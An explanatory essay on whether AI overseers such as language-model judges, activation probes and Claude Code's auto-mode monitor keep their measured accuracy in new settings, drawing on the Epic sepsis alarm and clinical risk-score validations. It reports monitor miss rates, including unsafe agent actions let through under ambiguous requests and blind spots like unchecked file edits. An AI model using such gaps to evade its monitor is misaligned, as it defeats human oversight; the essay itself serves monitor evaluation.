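# Does an AI overseer's demonstrated reliability carry over to a new setting?

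## What is measured when an overseer is called reliable

An AI overseer is an AI system that judges, monitors or filters the outputs or actions of another AI system. Developers build overseers because AI systems now write more text and take more actions than people could check. An overseer is tested in one setting, called the source setting, usually on a test set with known answers. It is then used in another, called the target setting, where nobody knows the right answers. Whether reliability carries over from one setting to the other is a familiar problem in medicine, where hospitals adopted a sepsis alarm based on its developer's own figures. The problem is more recent for AI.

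One kind of overseer is a language-model judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) gave their judges a question, a candidate answer and a reference answer, and told them to reply only with the probability that the candidate was correct, as a number between 0 and 1. Another kind is an activation probe, a much smaller and simpler classifier whose input is a model's activations (the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a text). *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes designed to detect cyberattack requests among the prompts sent to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini has to compute the activations anyway, so the only extra computation is running the probe.

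A monitor of agents checks what a model does as well as, or instead of, what it writes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for Claude Code, a coding agent that can run commands on a user's computer. Before a potentially risky command runs, a second language model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, and blocks the new command if the user has not authorised it. Anthropic reports that the monitor wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real actions. It let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. The monitor's miss rate was therefore about three times as high in one of its developer's tests as in the other. The 17% is also based on only nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

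### Consistent and correct

"Reliable" can mean that an overseer gives the same verdict twice, or that its verdict is right. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges and found two, both already in production use, that were reliable in the first sense but not the second. Both scored above 0.95 on test–retest reliability, which measures whether a judge repeats its verdict on the same material, but they also had a severe position bias, meaning that their verdicts depended on the order in which the answers appeared.

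*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) raises a related problem with the reliability coefficients that researchers have borrowed from the theory of exams. Such a coefficient depends partly on the samples being graded, so a low value does not necessarily mean the judge is poor. Measuring how often a judge wrongly accepts or rejects an answer requires gold labels, which are verdicts already known to be right.

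### The measures

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports results for ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Of the 894 women in the data, 434 had a malignant tumour. At an alarm threshold of 10% probability, ADNEX flagged 578 women, of whom 414 had a malignant tumour.

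Sensitivity is the share of true problems that a system flags (414 of 434, or 95%). Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it passes (296 of 460, or 64%). Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged cases that are true problems (414 of 578, or 72%). PPV is the measure that applies to someone answering an alarm, who knows only that the system flagged the case. Sensitivity and specificity are conditional on whether the problem is real, which nobody knows at the time.

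All three figures depend on the threshold, but AUROC, also called the c-statistic, does not. It measures discrimination, or how well the scores separate positive cases from negative ones. It is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the cases it scores 0.8 turn out positive. ADNEX ranked the women well by risk but was less well calibrated. It understated their risk, as there were 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied.

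The Brier score combines discrimination and calibration. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 0 or 1, and lower is better. The score depends on prevalence, the share of cases that are positive. A system that ignores its input and always states the prevalence *p* has a Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when half the cases are positive and about 0.001 when one in a thousand is. A monitor that gave every action a risk of 0.001 would therefore have a nearly perfect Brier score in the second case while catching nothing. This makes Brier scores much more useful for comparing systems on the same data than for comparing settings.

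### Ranking, probability and threshold

Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would not change the AUROC, because the patients would stay in the same order. But no patient could reach the 10% threshold, so even a woman at extremely high risk would be advised against the more extensive operation. Afrin and Shihab state the general rule that any strictly increasing change to the scores leaves the AUROC unchanged in every setting. Good ranking in a new setting is therefore no evidence that the probabilities are still right.

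The same thing can happen to an overseer in a new setting without anyone altering its scores. Suppose a monitor flags actions that score above 0.5. In testing, it gives two harmful actions 0.8 and 0.7, and two harmless ones 0.3 and 0.2. In the target setting, it scores all four lower, giving the harmful pair 0.40 and 0.35 and the harmless pair 0.10 and 0.05. The ranking is still perfect, but the monitor now misses both harmful actions because they score below the threshold.

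The 10% threshold for ovarian surgery means that doctors will accept up to nine unnecessary major operations for each one on a malignant tumour. That reasoning holds in any hospital with the same priorities, provided that about 10% of the tumours given a 10% risk are malignant. A threshold that a developer picked because it caught 95% of the problems in a test set has no such justification in a new setting. If only the probabilities have drifted, they can be recalibrated using labelled cases, without retraining the model. The usual recalibration methods keep the order of the cases, so they cannot fix a ranking that has become inaccurate.

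### Four ways for a setting to change

The overseer sees *x*, and *y* is the truth about it, either bad or harmless. Their joint distribution can be factored in two ways: p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y). *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes the standard kinds of distribution shift as changes to one factor while the other stays fixed.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the probability of each label given the input, p(y | x), stays the same. For example, a monitor for coding agents might move to a company whose agents run more database commands and fewer file deletions, but where any given command is as likely to be unauthorised as before.

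In label shift, p(y) changes while p(x | y) stays the same. For example, attacks might become rarer, but both attacks and harmless traffic would look the same as before.

Conditional shift, often called concept shift, is a change in p(y | x), meaning that the same input now has a different chance of being bad. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a real-world example. Sending code to a team's private repository is routine, but sending it to a public one can be a leak. A monitor that cannot see the destination cannot tell the two apart, so the chance that a given transfer is a leak depends on how many of the company's repositories are public. Anthropic has since changed its monitor to check the destination.

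A fourth change is in how cases are recorded or labelled. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) distinguishes acquisition shift, where a different scanner produces different images of the same anatomy, from annotation shift, where different experts or rules put different labels on the same image. For a monitor, an acquisition shift might be a logging update that cuts off long commands. An annotation shift might be a new rule that counts an action as bad when a review panel finds a breach of policy, rather than when the user refused it. Formally, a new labelling rule also changes p(y | x). It is worth naming separately because the agents may be behaving exactly as they did before, and the fix is then to relabel the cases or restore the old format.

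### A worked example of label shift

Suppose a developer tests a monitor with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.95 on 10,000 actions, 10% of them bad. The monitor flags 900 of the 1,000 bad actions and 450 of the 9,000 harmless ones. Of its 1,350 alarms, 900 are correct, so its positive predictive value (PPV) is about 67%.

The monitor is then used, with the same error rates, on traffic in which 0.1% of actions are bad. Out of 100,000 actions, 100 are bad, and it flags 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 harmless ones, which is 4,995. Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms are real, a PPV of about 2%, with some 55 false alarms for each true one.

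In general,

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).

An alarm from this monitor multiplies the odds that an action is bad by 0.90/0.05 = 18, so odds of 1 to 9 become 2 to 1, and odds of 1 to 999 become 18 to 999. To restore a PPV of 67% at the lower starting odds with the same sensitivity, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.045% instead of 5%.

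Stated probabilities become inaccurate in the same way. If a score of 0.8 was well calibrated on the test set, the same score in the new traffic corresponds to a probability of about 3.5%.

A prevalence of 0.1% is plausible. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI's monitor of its own internal coding agents had raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in tens of millions of sessions, and many of those came from staff deliberately testing the system. *HALLMARK* (2026) calculates PPV for language models that check whether citations in scientific papers are genuine. If 2% of entries are bad, GPT-5.1 has a PPV of 4.0%, so about 24 of every 25 entries it flags are false alarms. A more conservative model caught fewer bad citations but had a higher PPV because it raised far fewer false alarms.

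Prevalence also affects how far a judge's pass rate is from a model's true accuracy. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) considers a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If a model's true accuracy is 50%, the judge will pass 60% of its answers, and if the true accuracy is 90%, the judge will pass 84%. The two figures agree only when the true accuracy is 75%. Anyone who knows both of the judge's error rates can correct for the difference, as long as those rates still hold for the answers being judged.

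### What may be assumed to carry over

The worked example held sensitivity and specificity fixed. Van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, proves when this is justified. Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC depend only on p(x | y), the distribution of inputs within the bad cases and within the harmless ones. Label shift does not change p(x | y), so all three carry over. Calibration depends on p(y | x), which covariate shift does not change, so it carries over under covariate shift.

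The result for calibration requires the overseer's probability to be right at every input, not just on average, and the target setting to contain no kind of input that the source setting lacked. An overseer that is overconfident about code and underconfident about history may look well calibrated on an even mixture of the two, but it will be overconfident in a setting that contains only code.

| What changes | Sensitivity, specificity, AUROC | Calibration | PPV |
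|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of inputs (covariate shift) | May change | Carries over if right at every input | May change |
| Share of bad cases (label shift) | Carry over | Fails, but correctable if the new share is known | Changes by the formula above |
| Meaning of an input (conditional shift) | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Recording of inputs or outcomes | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee |

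Which row applies depends partly on how the input and the true label are causally related. For medical images, Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether editing the image would have changed the label. If it would, the image causes the label, and we would expect the mix of images to change. If the label is a laboratory result, editing the image would not change it, and we would expect the disease to become more or less common. The test seems to work for overseers as well. Editing a program changes whether it passes its unit tests, so a judge of code faces mainly covariate shift. Editing a prompt does not change what its author intended, so a detector of malicious users is closer to label shift. Often, though, a third factor influences both the input and the true label, and Van Amsterdam shows that neither guarantee holds when that factor shifts.

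Real cases seldom match the theory's pure cases. Van Amsterdam tested the theory on published heart-disease models. AUROC varied about eight times as much between studies for models that predict future outcomes as for diagnostic models, which fits the theory, but only 16 of the 1,170 validation studies concerned diagnostic models.

There is also evidence from medicine that a test's sensitivity and specificity vary between settings. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains that errors cluster among borderline cases, which are more common in some settings than in others. In its hypothetical example, a test for bacterial infection has a sensitivity and specificity of 97% when evaluators compare clearly infected hospital patients with orthopaedic patients, but a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92% in the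 general population. At a prevalence of 10%, the first pair of figures implies a PPV of 78% and the second a PPV of 50%, so a doctor who corrected only for prevalence would be far too confident in a positive result.

Overseers also face borderline cases. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code deliberately ambiguous requests. Its monitor let through 81% of the unsafe actions, or 70% excluding the file edits it is designed not to check. They attribute the difference from Anthropic's figure of 17% to the different workload, not to a flaw in Anthropic's measurement.

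Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, use the term external validity for whether evidence extends to the people, periods and workflows in which a system will be used. For an overseer, the question is which of its measured quantities carry over, under what assumption about the change of setting, and how to tell whether that assumption holds.

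Unlabelled traffic can show that the inputs or the scores have changed, but not whether the same inputs now call for different labels. Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can guarantee calibration from unlabelled target data without further assumptions. With labels, PPV in the target setting can be estimated from a few hundred alarms. Sensitivity takes far more labelling, because estimating it requires finding the bad actions that raised no alarm. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a random sample needs 100,000 actions to contain about 100 bad ones.

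## A hospital sepsis alarm adopted on its developer's figures

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection in which organs begin to fail. About a third of the patients who die in US hospitals have it. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software covers about half of US patients, released an alarm called the Epic Sepsis Model. It uses data already in the medical record to give each patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score at which the software alerts staff.

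A hospital that adopts a sepsis model to monitor its patients is in much the same position as a company that adopts a ready-made monitor for its AI systems, because in both cases the accuracy figures come from somewhere else. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) write in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that health systems commonly deploy such tools without testing them on their own patients.

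Epic developed its sepsis model on data from 405,000 hospital visits or stays, according to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) later compared that range with outside results. Even at 0.76, the model would give a patient who developed sepsis a higher score than one who did not about three times in four. Fierce Healthcare reported that by 2021, 170 Epic customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, were using the model.

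### The Michigan test

In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation of the model. They examined 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults at the university's medical centre between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations, or 7%. The model's AUROC was 0.63.

Michigan used an alert threshold of 6, within the range Epic recommended. At that threshold the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18%), and 843 of those patients had sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 patients with sepsis, or 67% of all cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

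Epic objected that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital needs to do before using the model. It said their threshold was low, which suits a rapid response team that wants to catch as many cases as possible, and that a higher one would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. That is true, but a higher threshold would also have missed more than 67% of the cases. The choice of threshold also cannot explain the AUROC, which does not depend on it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes this first version as a regression model with static coefficients, so a hospital could change the threshold but could not improve how the model ranked patients by risk.

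Epic also said that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. These were septic patients whom the model flagged but clinicians had not given antibiotics in time. Their number is a fair measure of what the alarm could have added, since clinicians treated the other 660 flagged sepsis patients promptly anyway. But staff would have had to respond to 6,971 flagged hospitalisations to find those 183, or about 38 for each patient.

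### What counted as sepsis, and from when

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed much of the gap to definitions. He said Epic had counted patients as septic if the hospital billed for sepsis, and had dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Billing practices vary between hospitals, and clinicians miss some cases. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he thought its definition was not the one that matters to hospitals or patients.

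This is an annotation shift. Dutta and colleagues cite a later validation that fits this explanation. It identified sepsis from diagnosis codes, and the model had an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. But it was done at a different hospital, so the definition of sepsis may not be the only reason for the result.

The model's measured accuracy depended even more on which scores were counted. Michigan researchers tested it again on data from 77,000 hospitalised adults, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the AUROC was 0.87 when they counted scores from the whole hospital stay. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53, barely better than guessing, when they counted only scores from before the first blood culture was ordered. Dutta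 and colleagues report 0.47 for scores from before any treatment.

All of these figures come from one model at one medical centre. A test that counted every score would have put the model above Epic's range at the same hospital where the 2021 study measured 0.63. The gap between the developer's figure and Michigan's therefore cannot be assumed to come entirely from the change of setting, because part of it may come from what each side chose to measure.

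The likely mechanism starts when a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The orders enter the medical record, and the model raises the patient's score because antibiotics are one of its predictors. Some hours later the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. The model is credited with predicting sepsis, even though it relied on the doctor's suspicion and its alert came too late to be of much use. An AI monitor would have the same flaw if its input included signs that a human reviewer had already stepped in, such as a suspended account.

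A predictor of this kind also makes a model depend on local prescribing habits. An antibiotic prescription is weaker evidence of sepsis where doctors prescribe freely than where they prescribe sparingly, so moving the model between two such hospitals is a conditional shift.

In response to the 2024 study, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that organisations using the model in other workflows had cut the odds of dying from sepsis by 44% and had given antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. Dutta and colleagues are cautious about the 44%, which came from comparing patients before and after the alarm was introduced. The comparison used billing codes to find sepsis cases, and staff newly alert to sepsis may have recorded more mild ones.

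A mediocre alarm can still help. In *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025), a sepsis alarm for children was less accurate at two emergency departments than its vendor had reported, but septic children received their first fluids about 17 minutes sooner after the alarm was introduced. Changes in mortality were not statistically significant. Staff had agreed to gather and discuss the patient whenever the alarm went off, and that routine may have contributed to the faster treatment. Results like these are a reason to keep an alarm, but they do not support the accuracy figures that led hospitals to adopt it.

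### Nine hospitals with one model

The model's accuracy varied widely within a single study, which definitions and timing cannot explain. *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance* (2023) covered more than 800,000 encounters at nine networked hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. Patel and colleagues obtained each hospital's figures from the researchers. The AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, below Epic's range at all nine hospitals.

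The Epic sepsis model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of encounters involved sepsis, and 0.72 at two where the rate was below 5%. It did not fall consistently as the sepsis rate rose, since one hospital with a rate of 8.2% had an AUROC of 0.70 and another with 6.5% had 0.60.

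A higher rate of sepsis does not by itself lower the AUROC. The researchers suggest that very sick patients often look septic when they are not, which makes it harder to tell the two groups apart, another example of the spectrum effect. Epic advised each health system to set its own threshold. This would have helped these hospitals control the number of alerts, but it would not have made the scores better at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it.

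Patel and colleagues pooled the outside validations of five Epic tools. The last column of the table below gives the lowest and highest AUROC in any one hospital or patient group.

| Epic tool | Epic's own AUROC | Pooled AUROC | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
| Deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
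| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |

Some of Epic's figures were too high, but its deterioration index, which predicts death or an unplanned move to intensive care, did about as well on average as Epic had reported. Even so, its AUROC was only 0.63 in a group of 500 Covid patients. A hospital that knew only the average would have had little idea how well the index would work on its own patients.

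Although the pooled 0.65 for sepsis covers 922,754 patients, nine of the eleven results behind it come from the nine-hospital study, and the other two are both from Michigan. In the meta-analysis, an estimated 99.7% of the variation among the eleven results reflects real differences rather than sampling error, so the spread is more informative than the average.

### A second version, trained at each site

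Epic released version 2 of the model in 2022. It replaced the regression with a large set of decision trees and let each health system train the model on its own past patients. Epic said that by August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

Wong and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the 2021 study, tested version 2 at four health systems. They collected 227,091 encounters from the period just after each system switched it on. All four had tuned the model to their own patients beforehand. To compare the sites, the researchers found the score threshold at each one that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

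| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory Healthcare | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Sepsis rate in the test | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score giving 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

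Version 2 was clearly better than version 1, which ran silently on the same patients and had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and a PPV of 7% to 14% at the same sensitivity. Version 1's AUROCs here are not directly comparable with the 0.63 from 2021, because these encounters included emergency visits as well as admissions, but they show that version 1 could reach Epic's original range at some hospitals.

The new version also seems to depend less on clinicians' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUROC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03 at each site. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 for version 2, close to what they found.

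The alert thresholds were much less consistent. To catch 60% of its cases, Michigan had to lower its threshold to 14, while Emory could use 37. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% at Emory's threshold. Using Michigan's threshold, Emory would have caught more than 60%, but with more false alarms. Epic suggests starting at 25, which is too high for Michigan to reach 60% and lower than the other three need.

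If the scores were accurate probabilities, a hospital could work out a threshold from how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed case, as in the earlier example of ovarian surgery. But Dutta and colleagues point out that a score of 60 from version 2 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. A hospital needs labelled cases of its own to find out what a given score means there.

PPV still differed across the four sites when sensitivity was fixed. MetroHealth had the best AUROC and specificity, but a lower PPV than Oregon because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. At Oregon's sepsis rate, MetroHealth's PPV would have been about 50% instead of 20%, with the same sensitivity and specificity.

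The AUROC for version 2 also leaves out some patients with sepsis. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, because those scores are unstable. The researchers therefore excluded patients who became septic in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the sensitivity at Michigan from 60% to about 42%. How quickly a hospital's laboratory returns blood counts thus affects how many patients the model can help, however accurate its predictions are.

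### Why local tuning is not transfer

The four AUROCs do not show that a single model kept its accuracy in four places. Dutta and colleagues describe how local training worked at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area health system. Epic supplied the model's structure, list of inputs and training settings. The health system matched the inputs to its own records and trained the model on about 250,000 of its own encounters.

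Each site, then, used the same procedure to make a different model. The results are evidence that the procedure works when a hospital has enough labelled cases to follow it, but they are little evidence of how a finished model would perform at a hospital with no labelled cases. Wong and colleagues note that they could not assess the untuned model, since every site had tuned it. The thresholds, such as 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, are scores from different models, so they need not have had the same meaning even for identical patients.

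Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the untuned version. They ran it silently at three hospitals in the Tufts Medicine system, also near Boston, and analysed 31,951 hospitalisations. It had an AUROC of 0.86 when judged by each patient's highest score, well within the range of the tuned models. At Epic's suggested threshold of 25, it caught 62% of sepsis cases with a PPV of 14.5%. On these measures, the untuned model carried over to a new health system, and the suggested threshold worked about as intended.

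The same study gives a reason to be cautious about that 0.86. For septic patients, the researchers used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else the highest score of the whole stay. They therefore did not count false alarms from earlier in a septic patient's stay. Most of the other patients went home within hours, which left little time for false alarms.

Ward staff have to decide whether to act on an alert when it appears, without knowing the patient's highest score for the whole stay. So the researchers also went through each stay hour by hour, took the highest score from the previous two hours, and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours. The average AUROC was 0.62 and the PPV was 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. When they muted repeat alerts for eight hours, as many hospitals do, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, probably because an early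 false alert often silenced a later, correct one.

Wong and colleagues found a smaller drop, measuring 0.75 to 0.85 for individual scores over a 12-hour horizon. Their models were tuned, and they pooled scores from all hours of the stay, which probably helped because most sepsis begins early and a model gains from giving high scores early. The hour-by-hour method removes that advantage. The accuracy of a repeated alarm depends heavily on whether it is tested per patient or per alert, and the same choice arises for a monitor that scores every action in a long session.

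### One model under three definitions

Dutta and colleagues kept the model and the patients the same and changed only the definition of sepsis. They ran Mass General Brigham's tuned version of the Epic model silently on 198,494 encounters in 2024 and scored it against three common definitions. Sepsis-3 is the usual choice in research, and the model's training data used it. SEP-1 is Medicare's standard for judging hospitals. The Adult Sepsis Event is the CDC's definition for tracking sepsis nationally.

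| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 5,832 | 2,366 | 3,881 |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| PPV at a balanced threshold | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| Median warning time | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

The AUROC varied by 0.09 with the definition of sepsis alone, almost as much as it varied among Wong and colleagues' four health systems. Two vendors could correctly report AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.85 for the same model on the same patients. SEP-1 gives the highest AUROC, but a larger share of alerts are false than under Sepsis-3 because it counts fewer than half as many cases.

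The choice of patients had a larger effect. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and only 0.3% of those patients had sepsis. Many were presumably easy to rule out. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, who accounted for 4,328 of the 5,832 Sepsis-3 cases, the AUROC was 0.75 instead of 0.89. A developer can raise an AUROC considerably by including many cases that are easy to rule out, whether the test is of a sepsis alarm or an AI monitor.

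None of the three definitions is a gold standard. Sepsis-3, as these studies applied it, requires that a clinician suspected an infection and acted on it, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treated cannot count as a miss. A live alarm may also prompt the orders that make a patient count as a positive case. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results. They found that sepsis rates did not change after version 2 was introduced, which makes a large effect less likely, although all four sites had already been using version 1.

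### Sepsis Watch at Summa Health

A different sepsis model appears to have worked well in a new setting. Duke Health in North Carolina developed Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning model, for its own emergency department. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it on 205,005 encounters at the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960 across the four sites. They concluded that the model was robust and portable, with little variation between sites.

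Sepsis Watch moved to new hospitals but stayed in emergency departments, whereas Epic's version 1 was used across whole hospitals, including cancer wards and intensive care. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, an earlier account by Sepsis Watch's developers of its use at Duke, cautioned that they had not shown how well it worked outside the emergency department.

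Sepsis models also tend to do best in emergency departments. At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. But the setting probably doesn't fully explain Sepsis Watch's performance at Summa. Dutta and colleagues cite a study of a single emergency department in which version 1 had an AUROC of 0.77 and version 2 had 0.90. Sepsis Watch did better at Summa than version 1 did in that study, and about as well as or better than version 2.

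The studies also differed in independence. The Michigan researchers had no part in building Epic's model, whereas Duke researchers took part in the Summa study. The Summa result shouldn't be dismissed for that reason, but a replication by an outside group would carry more weight.

Most alarms could still be false despite the high AUROCs. Valan and colleagues report an area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the PPV averaged over all levels of sensitivity, of 0.177 to 0.252. Epic's tuned version 2 had 0.24 at Mass General Brigham under Sepsis-3. The comparison is rough because the measure depends on how common sepsis is, but it suggests that Summa's staff would have faced a similar share of false alarms. Summa would also need to check Duke's alert threshold on its own patients, because a steady AUROC does not show that the same threshold would suit both hospitals.

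## Clinical risk scores tested across hospitals, countries and decades

Epic's sepsis alarm is a single product, and its record could be unusually bad. Medicine has much broader evidence on the same question, because researchers have published risk scores for decades and others have tested many of them on new patients. Testing a finished model on cases from a place or period not used to build it is called external validation.

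### How much accuracy the models lose

In *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models*, Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues (2022) ran 158 tests of 104 published heart-disease models on patient records from clinical trials. The median AUROC was 0.76 on the developers' own patients and 0.64 on the trial patients. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, so the typical model lost nearly half of its advantage over chance.

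Part of that loss arises because trials enrol patients who resemble one another, and similar patients are harder to rank by risk. To separate this effect from errors in the models, Gulati and colleagues calculated the AUROC that each model would have had on the trial patients if its probabilities had been exactly right for them. The median was 0.68, so the narrower mix of patients explains the drop from 0.76 to 0.68, and errors in the models explain the further drop to 0.64.

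Going by those medians, patient mix would account for two-thirds of the fall, but subtracting them is imprecise because only 111 of the 158 tests had a developer's AUROC to compare with. Gulati and colleagues put the share at about half. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites the same medians and arrives at a third, apparently because it counts the step between 0.64 and 0.68 as the effect of patient mix. The share also differed by disease. For models of acute coronary syndrome (heart attacks and unstable angina), the median fell from 0.76 to 0.70, but the patient mix allowed at most 0.71, so these models ranked patients about as well as anyone could have expected.

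Calibration was worse. The average gap between predicted and actual risk was about half the average risk, so in a trial where 10% of patients had a heart attack, a typical prediction was off by five percentage points.

Whether an error of that size matters depends on the decision. Gulati and colleagues measured this with net benefit, which for *n* patients and a treatment threshold *t* is

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t).

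In a net benefit calculation, nine false positives cancel out one true positive at the 10% threshold used for ovarian surgery. Gulati and colleagues called a model harmful if its net benefit was lower than the better of treating everyone and treating no one. Only 8% of the 132 tests showed harm with the threshold set at the average risk, compared with 55% at half the average and 44% at twice the average, and 91% showed harm somewhere in that range. Even rough information about risk helps when the decision is a close call for the average patient. But when the default is clearly right for most patients, a model has to be accurate to justify departing from it. An AI monitor is usually in this harder situation. If 0.1% of actions are bad and the monitor blocks anything above a 10% risk, its threshold is a hundred times the average risk.

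Losses are smaller in the published literature. *Using Different Data Sets to Test How Well Clinical Prediction Models Work*, a longer report from the same project, collected 2,030 external validations of 1,382 heart-disease models. The median loss of discrimination, as a share of the advantage over chance, was 11%, compared with 49% in the project's own tests. The narrow mix of patients in trials accounts for some of the difference. Another likely reason is that developers often test their own models. And 58% of the models had no external validation, so their losses are unknown.

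Two features predicted how much performance a model would lose. The loss was 3.7% when the new patients closely resembled the old ones and 17.2% when the resemblance was distant. It was 0.9% for models built with sound statistical methods and 12% for the rest. Sound methods were rare, and only 20 of the 556 models the project graded had a low risk of bias.

Deep learning algorithms have the same problem. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 86 algorithms that read medical images. On outside data, 81% did worse, 49% by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 24% by at least 0.10. The review found no study characteristic associated with the size of the drop, so a hospital could not have predicted which algorithms would hold up by reading how their developers had tested them.

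*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025), a smaller and newer review, was more encouraging. It covered six studies, with a median fall in AUROC of about 0.03. One model that classified bone metastases went from 92.3% accuracy to 91.1%. Another, which detected neck fractures, had about the same sensitivity when researchers tested it on older trauma patients (86%, compared with 85% originally), but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%, a drop that a check for missed fractures alone would not have revealed. That test included only 50 patients without a fracture, so the true specificity could be anywhere from about 56% to 81%, still well below the original 94%.

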